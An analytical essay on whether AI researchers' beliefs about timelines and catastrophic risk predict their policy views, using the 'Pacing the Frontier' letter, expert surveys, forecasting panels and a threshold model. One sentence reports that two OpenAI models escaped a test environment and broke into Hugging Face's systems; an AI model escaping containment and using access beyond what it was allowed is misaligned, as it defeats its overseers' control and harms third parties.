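### What a signature on "Pacing the Frontier" reveals

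Employees of AI companies published a more cautious letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

The signatories warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing this kind of development. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

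The signatories wanted that option, but they did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and "they don't want a pause". It would therefore be wrong to count the signatures as votes for a slowdown or to compare them directly with the 35% of researchers who preferred slower progress in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

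The request was mild enough to attract people with very different views on regulation. They include Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, who earlier argued that society should wait for concrete evidence of specific risks. Someone with that view can still support building the tools in case the evidence arrives.

A signature may also reflect where someone works. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both companies soon endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. Employees who might have hesitated to criticise their company could sign this letter without doing so, and some may have felt expected to sign. Others apparently still saw a risk in signing publicly.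 akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the first day's signatory list, shows that 267 people, nearly a quarter of those listed, signed anonymously.

Not all of the signatories were researchers. The same list includes a recruiter, a content producer and at least one account executive. Only 70 people left a public comment, and those who chose to explain themselves may not be typical of the rest.

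Recent events may also have affected the number of signatures. The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. David Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many people probably signed out of a general unease that had several causes. We can't tell from the list whether the incident changed the signatories' beliefs about AI or made people who were already worried more willing to say so.

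The list cannot measure the link between beliefs and policy views because it leaves out the people who did not sign. Suppose 500 of a company's 5,000 employees sign, and 90% of the signers fear losing control of AI. The list would be the same whatever the other employees believe, but the correlation between fear and signing would depend on their beliefs. If 90% of them share the fear, the correlation is zero. If only 30% do, it is about 0.38, and the fear accounts for 14% of the variation in signing.

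The letter also combines a belief with a policy request, so people could not endorse one without the other. An employee who feared a loss of control but distrusted the US government had reason not to sign, as did one who wanted the tools but thought the warning was exaggerated. Belief and policy preference may therefore match more closely among the signatories than among employees in general.

Researchers could measure the link by sending the same short questionnaire to random samples of signers and of their colleagues at the same companies. It would have to ask about the warning and the request separately, and ask non-signers whether they had seen the letter, since only people who knew about it could have chosen not to sign.

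## Surveys of AI safety staff

AI safety staff think about timelines, risk and policy as part of their jobs, so their policy views might follow from their beliefs more closely than other researchers' do. The most recent detailed evidence is a February 2026 survey by the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Of the attendees surveyed, 59 agreed to make their answers public. The results include a correlation between two beliefs, but they don't include any correlation between a belief and support for a law or a pause.

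### Timelines and risk among Summit attendees

The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Two attendees with the same estimate could therefore have been worried about different things.

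The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy and do them better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by 2033. About 22% of respondents put the 50% date at 2030 or earlier, and 73% at 2035 or earlier. Several said their dates were later because the definition included manual work.

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, which just includes zero. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, and predicting them from timelines would reduce the typical error only to about 23 points.

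The link might be stronger in a group with a wider range of views, since nearly everyone at the Summit was already worried (range restriction). Even the lowest risk estimate, 5%, equalled the median answer to a similar question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

Researchers' timelines and risk estimates overlap so little that neither can be used as a proxy for the other. If an analyst found that timelines predict support for a pause, they would still have to test whether risk estimates do too.

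### Where attendees wanted more effort

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). Respondents most clearly favoured preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by establishing a permanent authoritarian state. This problem averaged 0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources.

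The respondents behind that average differed by timeline. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing a misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. This is the survey's closest link between a belief and a preference, and its direction fits the common assumption.

The organisers' write-up gives the direction of the split but not its size, though the overall average allows a rough illustration. The median year was 2033, so at most 29 people expected AGI by 2032. If exactly 29 did, and they averaged 0.2, the overall average implies that the other 30 averaged about −0.47. If individual answers had a standard deviation of one point, the correlation between having a short timeline and wanting more resources would then be about 0.33, and timelines would account for 11% of the variation in answers. A smaller gap between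 the two groups would also fit the write-up's description.

The write-up reports this split for only one of the problems on the list. If the organisers looked for similar splits on the others and found none, the one they reported is more likely to be due to chance. Timelines may also not explain the split, because people with short timelines tended to give higher risk estimates, and those estimates could have shaped their preferences instead.

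Wanting to shift a community's effort towards a problem is different from supporting a law or a pause. An attendee might want a ban on superintelligent AI and still think that misalignment already gets a large enough share of the community's money. One respondent said their answers reflected which problems seemed most neglected, not which were most important. The list did not include a pause as a category, and another respondent wanted to add "slowdown/pause/moratorium" as a separate item and devote much more effort to it.

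One commenter on the results pointed out that respondents could also have read the question in two ways. Some may have imagined the whole budget growing and asked for more of nearly everything. Others may have assumed a fixed budget and taken resources from one problem to give to another. With a fixed budget, a vote for less work on misalignment might only mean that the respondent cared more about authoritarian takeover.

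In a separate question, respondents chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. These leaders evidently wanted more effort to influence governments and companies, but the question didn't cover what either should do.

### The dispute over who was invited

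The same commenter objected that the organisers had invited people from one intellectual circle, centred on effective altruism and a few research hubs. The commenter estimated that this circle represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Widely read memos by prominent members of the circle had also promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, so that problem's high score might reflect attendees repeating what they had just read.

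The organiser who replied agreed that the event selected for certain views, as one would expect of a meeting on existential risk, and that some people answered the survey after reading the memos. But attendees had voted for the memos that became most prominent, and many had probably formed their opinions earlier. The organiser thought many had probably completed the survey before engaging with the memos, but didn't have full data to confirm this.

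Another commenter listed five groups that the organisers might have missed, including academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause on AI. An attendee thought that about half of the five were decently represented. Missing the academics and the pause campaigners would matter most for measuring how beliefs relate to policy preferences. Pause campaigners are likely to hold stronger policy views than most attendees, and academic researchers are likely to give lower risk estimates. With more of both, a survey would have a wider range of beliefs and preferences to compare.

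### Earlier estimates of risk from misalignment

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, ran an earlier survey of people working on long-term AI risk in 2021. It reached staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 people replied. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports how likely they thought it was that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two causes. The median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

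Comparing a person's two answers gives a rough measure of how difficult they think alignment is. According to the survey notes, someone might give a lower answer to the question about research if they thought misalignment would remain dangerous even after an enormous research effort. For example, if two researchers both give a 30% chance of disaster from misaligned AI, the one who also answers 30% to the question about research thinks enough research would prevent nearly all of these disasters, while the one who answers 5% thinks most would happen anyway.

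The first researcher has a strong reason to fund safety research, while the second, who has the same overall risk estimate, has more reason to want AI companies to slow down or stop. Bensinger asked about neither policy, so we cannot tell from the answers whether people reason this way. A future survey could test this by asking about both.

Risk estimates varied widely by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, the median estimate was 70% among the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer and 26% among the 22 who named another organisation.

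A survey of 75 people at an overlapping set of organisations found a median of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse. MIRI staff made up a much smaller share of its sample than of Bensinger's. The answer format may also have affected the estimates, since Bensinger let people write in any probability, while the other survey offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

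### Support for safety practices at AI companies

The 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues asked about policies but not beliefs. It listed 50 practices, and on average 85% of the 51 experts agreed that companies should adopt each one, while fewer than 5% disagreed.

Such broad agreement leaves little variation for beliefs to explain. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording contributed to it. For example, respondents strongly supported pausing development if a company detects dangerous capabilities, with an average of 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2. Because the pause begins only if such capabilities appear, someone who thinks they are decades away can agree as easily as someone who expects them next year. Respondents might have disagreed much more about which capabilities should trigger a pause and how long it should last.

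Support was high in every sector. People at AI companies agreed with the practices most on average, though they were not the most supportive group for every practice.

| Average support (−2 to 2) | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 practices | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Scrutiny by other AI companies | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Access for independent researchers | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
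| Telling a state body before deployment | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Company staff gave more support than everyone else to scrutiny by outside researchers and rival companies, but less to informing the state. They also gave less support to pausing after a dangerous finding, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 for everyone else. They may have favoured measures that left decisions with companies. But none of these differences on single practices was statistically significant, and some groups had only 13 people.

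Schuett and colleagues found significant differences between company staff and the other two groups when they pooled all 50 practices. But the size of their test statistics implies that they treated each rating as coming from a different person, when each person gave about 45. A few people inclined to agree with most statements could then make a difference between groups look more certain than it is. They also chose respondents for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so those from AI companies were probably more interested in safety than their typical colleague.

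### Alignment researchers and a slowdown

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey by the company AE Studio of about 125 alignment researchers, most of them recruited through posts on the discussion site LessWrong. More than 60% supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the alignment problem before AGI arrives.

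Berg and colleagues write that these two results naturally pair with each other. That may well be true, but the write-up compares only the overall results and does not report whether the respondents most pessimistic about alignment were also the most likely to want a slowdown.

Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so at least a tenth of the sample must have supported a slowdown without expecting AGI that soon. Respondents also wrongly predicted that their colleagues generally expected AGI within five years, so even people in the field may overestimate how much short timelines explain their colleagues' support for a slowdown.

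Despite support for a slowdown, respondents generally disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might make AI more capable. Berg and colleagues suggest that these researchers think the rest of the field is moving so fast that their own contribution would make little difference.

Berg and colleagues used respondents' scores on personality and moral values to predict their views on alignment questions. Their method, a random forest, builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and combines their predictions. It did better than chance. Of these scores, the best predictor of views on slowing AI was how much a respondent valued liberty, which includes resistance to government control.

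The model used only psychological scores as predictors and left out beliefs about AI, such as timelines and views on alignment, so this result doesn't show that values matter more than those beliefs. The ranking of predictors also doesn't show whether people who value liberty support a slowdown more or less, or how much of the variation liberty explains. They would probably support it less if they imagined a government enforcing it, but the question didn't specify who would slow AI development or how.

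The question also combined a complete pause with a dramatic slowdown. In a later exchange, Berg conceded that it was too vague to show which of the two options researchers supported. The question was meant to find out whether they considered the current speed of progress acceptable.

One critic suspected that the sample was junior and not very involved in the field. Berg replied that about 80% of respondents were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Readers have reanalysed the answers, and Berg mentions one who compared support for a pause with how much respondents had published.

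The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could correlate support for a slowdown with both timelines and optimism about alignment. A sample of about 125 people gives a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25 or stronger. Controlling for the liberty score would then show whether beliefs still predict support among people with similar values. Of the surveys of safety staff, this one offers the easiest test of the common assumption with existing data.

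A more recent project is too small for such a test. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, from July 2026, asked a panel of 15 alignment researchers a set of questions and invited readers to answer them too. A sample of 15 people gives a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.67 or larger. The readers' answers could provide a larger sample, but readers who choose to vote may not be safety staff.

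### A proposal to ask researchers when they would stop work

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a survey of employees at seven leading AI companies in the United States and China. Respondents would say whether they would publicly promise to pause their work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough employees at every company made the same promise. During the pause, they could take leave, walk out or work only on safety. If enough people were interested, a website would then collect the pledges and keep the names secret until enough employees at every company had signed.

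The condition addresses a common reason for not acting on a belief, which is that acting alone would achieve nothing. The proposal's author suspects that many researchers think AI development is too fast but keep working for this reason, and worries that the public takes their continued work as a sign that the risks are small. Evidence that researchers with high risk estimates signed the conditional pledge but would not stop alone would support this explanation.

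The survey would also need to ask about beliefs, because the proposal relies on earlier surveys for evidence that researchers are worried. It could be more informative if it also asked each person the minimum number of colleagues who would have to join them and the longest they would stop work. One researcher might stop for six months if 50 people at each company did, and another for one month if 500 did, but a yes or no answer to a single version of the pledge would not show that difference.

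A refusal would still be hard to interpret. Someone who fears a catastrophe might be unable to go without pay, and an employee on a US work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Chinese researchers might face closer government scrutiny. The survey would measure willingness to accept personal hardship as well as policy preference. Asking separately about a government-imposed pause that protected everyone's job would help to distinguish the two.

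The organisers would also have to confirm, without alerting employers, that respondents worked at the companies. The author had no real solution to this problem. The author also thought the survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a partner such as a university. The author was unable to lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it up. It is unclear whether anyone has done so.

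## Forecasters, probabilities and acceptable risk

Most people who gave risk estimates in the surveys described so far had no forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute puts similar questions to people who have one. Every month, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and "superforecasters", most of whom earned the title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament.

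LEAP has collected panelists' detailed beliefs about how fast AI will improve and how much harm it might do, but it has published far less about what they want governments to do.

### Rapid progress and the risk of catastrophe

LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. This excludes permanent disempowerment, which the AI Impacts question includes. In LEAP's ninth survey, or Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these median estimates from the experts:

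| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the risk is about 12 times higher by 2030 and five times higher by 2050 and 2100. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

Even so, people's risk estimates do not appear to depend mainly on their timelines. Suppose that two forecasters accept the median estimates for 2100 and, for simplicity, that progress must be either slow or rapid. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance, which makes the overall risk 2.8%. The other gives it a 40% chance, which makes the risk 5.2%. The second risk estimate is less than twice the first, although the forecasters' timelines are very different. Even if one were certain of slow progress and the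 other of rapid progress, their estimates would differ only fivefold. Attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave estimates from 5% to 95%, a nineteenfold range. Most of that disagreement must therefore come from something other than timelines, such as different views of what highly capable AI would do.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of the US economy. Experts disagreed about long-run growth and employment mainly because they held different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, not about how fast AI would improve.

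The fivefold difference also doesn't mean that experts think a pause would remove four fifths of the risk. The two scenarios differ in what AI can do by 2030, and progress might be slow because the research turned out to be hard. If governments instead stopped companies from building systems they already knew how to build, the remaining risks could be different, for example because some developers might carry on in secret.

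Members of the public may not connect how likely an AI development is with how dangerous it would be. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 scenarios for what AI might do in future. A scenario's perceived likelihood was almost unrelated to its perceived risk or benefit. This result compares scenarios, not people, so it does not show whether the people who expect the most from AI also fear it the most.

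### How far new evidence might change estimates

In the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, held in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the chance of human extinction from AI this century. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate as nearly 3%, but that was the median among AI experts. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

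In a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the institute recruited 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20% to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants then searched for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

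Resolving one of the best cruxes they found would be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. This is an average over the possible answers to the question, weighted by how likely participants thought each one was. A surprising answer could change their estimates more, but the low average means they considered such an answer unlikely or thought it would not persuade them.

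The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. A sceptic could therefore take the long-term danger seriously and still see no reason for a pause now.

The institute chose these participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them is wider than it would be in a typical group of researchers. But the study still gives reason to doubt that evidence will settle policy disputes, because even if risk estimates fully determined policy views, the evidence participants expected by 2030 would not resolve most of their disagreement.

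### What governments will do and what they should do

A survey can ask whether a government will adopt a policy, what would happen if it did, or whether it should. Only the last question measures a policy preference.

In Wave 9, panelists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action. These forecasts are not evidence of whether a panelist would welcome a restriction, because someone who dreads government control of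 AI could consider it almost certain.

The Forecasting Research Institute's posts on Waves 4, 8 and 9 report no question about what governments should do. The Wave 4 post, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covers coding tests, hiring, company valuations and data centres. Waves 5 to 7 dealt with robotics, the economy, and security and geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) analyses panelists' forecasts from the first three waves and the reasons they gave for them.

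LEAP may still have asked about policy preferences, because the posts cover only highlights. Good Judgment, a commercial forecasting firm, criticizes the post on Wave 5 in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) for lacking nuance found in the full report.

Wave 8 included a question about whether AI will be good for the country, which is closer to a policy view than most of LEAP's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Many panelists probably expect both a serious accident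 or attack and a good overall result, so we can't tell from either answer whether they want AI to slow down.

### Support for economic policies

The institute did ask for policy preferences in its separate study of the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. For each of six policies, respondents estimated its effects and the probability that the United States would adopt it by the end of 2026, and said whether the country should adopt it.

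Four of the six, such as retraining for displaced workers, concerned jobs and incomes. The other two would affect AI development directly. A "Manhattan Project for AI" would spend about 0.4% of US economic output each year on making AI more capable, and a compute tax would charge organisations that use very large amounts of electricity for AI. None of the six was a pause or a safety rule.

| Group | Support the Manhattan Project | Support the compute tax |
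|---|---|---|
| Economists | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| AI experts | 34.6% | 42.3% |
| Superforecasters | 21.1% | 44.7% |
| General public | 44.6% | 55.2% |

The widest gap in support for the Manhattan Project was between economists and superforecasters, with economists more than twice as likely to support it. Beliefs about the pace of AI do not explain this gap, because the two groups gave almost the same average probability of rapid progress by 2030 (14.0% for economists and 12.6% for superforecasters).

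Respondents' economic forecasts also explain little about their policy preferences. AI experts predicted that the project would add 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, depending on the scenario, while economists predicted 0.2 to 0.3 points. Yet the AI experts were less likely to support it. Economists expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or on the share of adults in the labour force, but 62.3% of them supported it. Only 13.7% supported a job guarantee, although they expected it to raise that share more than any other policy. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' preferences depend mainly on broader economic and social considerations.

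Predictions of what the government would do were an even poorer guide to preferences. Among superforecasters, 76.3% supported the retraining policy, but the median superforecaster gave it only a 3.5% chance of adoption by the end of 2026.

All of these comparisons use group averages, but individual answers would allow a better test. Karger and colleagues split respondents by the probability they gave to rapid progress, but the published tables compare these groups' forecasts of growth and employment, not their support for policies. With individual answers from all 159 economists, AI experts and superforecasters, an analyst would have a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.22 or stronger between expecting rapid progress and supporting the Manhattan Project. With the 52 AI experts alone, the correlation would have to be about 0.38 to be as detectable.

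Respondents judged each policy without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. Someone who would support a job guarantee only if AI replaced most workers might therefore have answered "no" or "unsure". Asking respondents to judge each policy under each scenario would show whether they think the right policy depends on how fast AI improves.

LEAP could also help establish whether beliefs change before policy views do, because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Wave 8 repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large an impact AI will have by 2040, on a ten-level scale. About a quarter of returning participants had changed their answer by more than one level. In Wave 4, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% on a difficult coding test in 2026, and soon after the survey closed a model scored 33%. If LEAP asked the same policy question before and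 after a surprise like this, it could check whether the people whose forecasts changed most also changed their policy views.

### The threshold model

People with the same risk estimate may differ in how much risk they would accept. In a simple threshold model, a person supports a pause when their risk estimate exceeds their risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would accept continued development. James Koppel, who signed the pause letter, objected to even a 1% chance of human extinction, so his threshold is very low. Will Rinehart's is high because he would accept large existential risks if advanced AI reduced mortality.

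Suppose Anna puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but would accept up to 30% because she expects AI to cure many diseases. Ben puts the chance at 2% but would accept no more than 1%. Ben would therefore support a pause and Anna would oppose it, even though her risk estimate is ten times his.

To see how well risk estimates would predict support in a large group, it helps to use logarithms, which treat a rise from 0.1% to 1% as equal to a rise from 1% to 10%. A person's leaning towards a pause is the log of their estimate minus the log of their threshold, and they support a pause if the result is above zero. Suppose both logs follow a bell curve with the same variance, *V*, and are unrelated. The variance of the leaning is then *V* + *V* = 2*V*, so risk estimates explain half of it, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71.

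Most surveys record only whether a person supports a pause, not how strongly they lean. If the answers split evenly between yes and no, losing this detail would reduce the share of variation that risk estimates explain from 50% to about 32% (a factor of 2/π). If only 10% supported a pause, the share would fall to about 17%.

These results depend on how widely estimates and thresholds vary:

| Standard deviation of log estimates | Variance explained in the leaning | Variance explained in an evenly split yes-or-no answer |
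|---|---|---|
| Half that of log thresholds | 20% | 13% |
| Equal to that of log thresholds | 50% | 32% |
| Twice that of log thresholds | 80% | 51% |

Probability estimates correlate less strongly with policy views when the estimates vary little, an effect called range restriction. The correlation should be much stronger in a group like the one in the 2024 study, where the two sides' median estimates differed by a factor of more than 150, unless people's thresholds for acceptable risk varied just as widely.

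People may also disagree about whether a pause would work. Someone who thinks developers in other countries would carry on might see little point in a pause. We can account for this belief by multiplying each person's risk estimate by the share of the risk they think a pause would remove. The threshold then becomes the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a pause. For example, a person with a 20% estimate who thinks a pause would remove a twentieth of the risk expects a reduction of one percentage point. Another with a 4% estimate who thinks a pause would halve the risk expects a reduction of two points, and so has more reason to support a pause.

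If the log of this third factor also has variance *V* and is unrelated to the others, the variance of the leaning rises to 3*V*. Risk estimates then explain only a third of that variance, and about 21% of the variance in an evenly split yes-or-no answer.

In reality, estimates and thresholds may be related. Cautious people might have both high estimates and low thresholds. In the version of the model without the third factor, a correlation of −0.5 between the two logs would raise the share of the leaning that estimates explain from 50% to 75%. The correlation might instead be positive if people who wanted AI development to continue raised their thresholds along with their estimates. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the share to 25%.

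Beliefs can explain a modest share of the variance and still matter to each person's decision. In this model, everyone would change their mind about a pause if their risk estimate moved far enough. Suppose that one standard deviation is a factor of ten for both estimates and thresholds, that the two are unrelated, and that half of the group supports a pause. If new evidence led everyone to cut their estimate to a fifth, as large a change as the difference between LEAP's rapid and slow scenarios for 2100, support would fall to about 31%.

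### A survey that asked for both numbers

Some studies compare experts' risk estimates with a threshold that the experts did not choose. In a survey by the University of Queensland and the research group MIT FutureTech, 272 AI experts judged that AI had at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years (University of Queensland, 2026). According to IDM, that level would be "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks and would normally require action to reduce the risk. But this comparison doesn't show how much risk the experts themselves would accept.

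One survey did ask respondents for their own threshold, but they were national security practitioners, not AI researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports on 111 practitioners surveyed between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They included current and former civilian officials, military officers, and academic or technical experts on AI, cybersecurity, nuclear policy or defence strategy. Nearly all (93%) had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, was a partner in the survey and supported it.

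In the survey, 40% of respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. Among those who gave both a risk estimate and an acceptable level of risk, 61% put the risk "at or above the level they themselves deem acceptable".

These two results imply that many respondents would accept only a low risk. If those who answered both questions resembled the whole sample, at least 21% must have put the risk below 5% but still at or above the highest level they would accept. Counting only people with estimates of 5% or more as worried would miss this group.

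The 61% figure does not measure support for a pause. It includes people whose estimate equalled their threshold, which could be common because people tend to choose round numbers. Someone who answered 0% to both questions would count. The institute's summary doesn't give the exact wording of the question about acceptable risk. A respondent could also call a risk unacceptable while thinking that a pause would not reduce it.

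The published results on policy cover rules for particular uses of AI, not a general pause. On cybersecurity, 93% of respondents favoured some regulatory standard and 85% wanted oversight before AI systems reach the capabilities in question. They disagreed about the form of regulation, with 36% supporting a mix of federal and sector-specific rules, 31% preferring standards set sector by sector, and 26% wanting mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. On nuclear command and control, 62% backed red lines against specific uses of AI.

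If the same people answered all of these questions, at least 82% of those who considered the risk acceptable must still have favoured a cybersecurity standard. Support was so broad that whether a respondent's estimate reached their threshold could explain at most about 12% of the variation in support, even if every opponent considered the risk acceptable.

The choice between types of regulation would be a better test, because opinions on it were more divided. The Institute for Security and Technology calls its analysis primarily descriptive and does not report whether respondents whose risk estimates exceeded their own thresholds were more likely to want mandatory federal requirements. Its team could check this with the individual answers, and could also measure whether respondents differ more in their estimates or in their thresholds.

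## Employer, gender, country and familiarity with safety research

Researchers with the same beliefs about AI may still want different policies, perhaps because they work for different employers or grew up under different governments. Several surveys compare such groups. They mostly publish percentages and averages, which can be converted into approximate correlations. Most of these correlations are below 0.25.

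Groups may differ in their policy views because they differ in their beliefs. If women want stricter rules than men because they see more risk, for example, the gender gap reflects an effect of beliefs on policy views. Testing this would require comparing men and women who hold the same beliefs, and few published analyses do so.

### Employer

The broadest comparison is between people who work on AI and everyone else. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) reports 2024 surveys of 1,013 US experts, all of them authors or presenters at AI conferences, and 5,410 other US adults. 56% of the experts but 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet similar shares of the two groups, 56% of the experts and about six in ten of the public, worried more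 that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far.

Shared worries may explain this, since people with different overall expectations could still want the same rules if they worry about the same specific harms. Large majorities of both the public and the experts were highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information, and 55% of each were highly concerned about bias. They disagreed far more about job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of the experts. The question on regulation was also so broad that someone who wants labels on AI-generated images and someone who wants a ban on advanced AI could both think the government will do too little.

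Among the experts, 60% of those at universities and 39% of those at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That is a correlation of about 0.2, so employer accounts for at most about 4% of the variation in their confidence. University experts were also more likely to want more control over how AI is used in their own lives (61% against 50%), a correlation of about 0.1.

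In the University College London survey, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers said companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train on text or images. O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors, and the gap corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.03. Industry researchers were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, so a difference in beliefs again came with little difference in a policy view.

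In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found few differences by employer. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how openly researchers should share their work, industry researchers gave trained models an average of 3.05 and academics 3.54 (a correlation of about 0.18). Zhang and colleagues report no significant differences between the sectors in views on openness, and one gap of this size among seven items could easily be chance. The direction does make sense, since a company that publishes a model may be giving away its product. The sectors gave almost the same priority to safety research.

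Industry researchers were not always more permissive than academics. They were more opposed to work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (−0.54 against −0.19 on a scale from −2 to 2). The two groups were almost equally opposed to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

Field's survey found larger differences, but mainly between safety researchers and everyone else. Most safety researchers wanted to wait for AGI, while about 36% of industry staff preferred rapid development. Field's percentages imply that only about 14 industry staff answered, so the 36% is probably five people, and the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 60%. The groups also held different beliefs, as their average agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 5 shows:

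| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were much less likely than academics and industry staff to call AGI distant or its risks overstated, so their preference for waiting could come entirely from their beliefs. Academics and industry staff differed by less than half a point on each of these statements, which is within sampling error. Industry staff were the least likely to think safety work wastes time.

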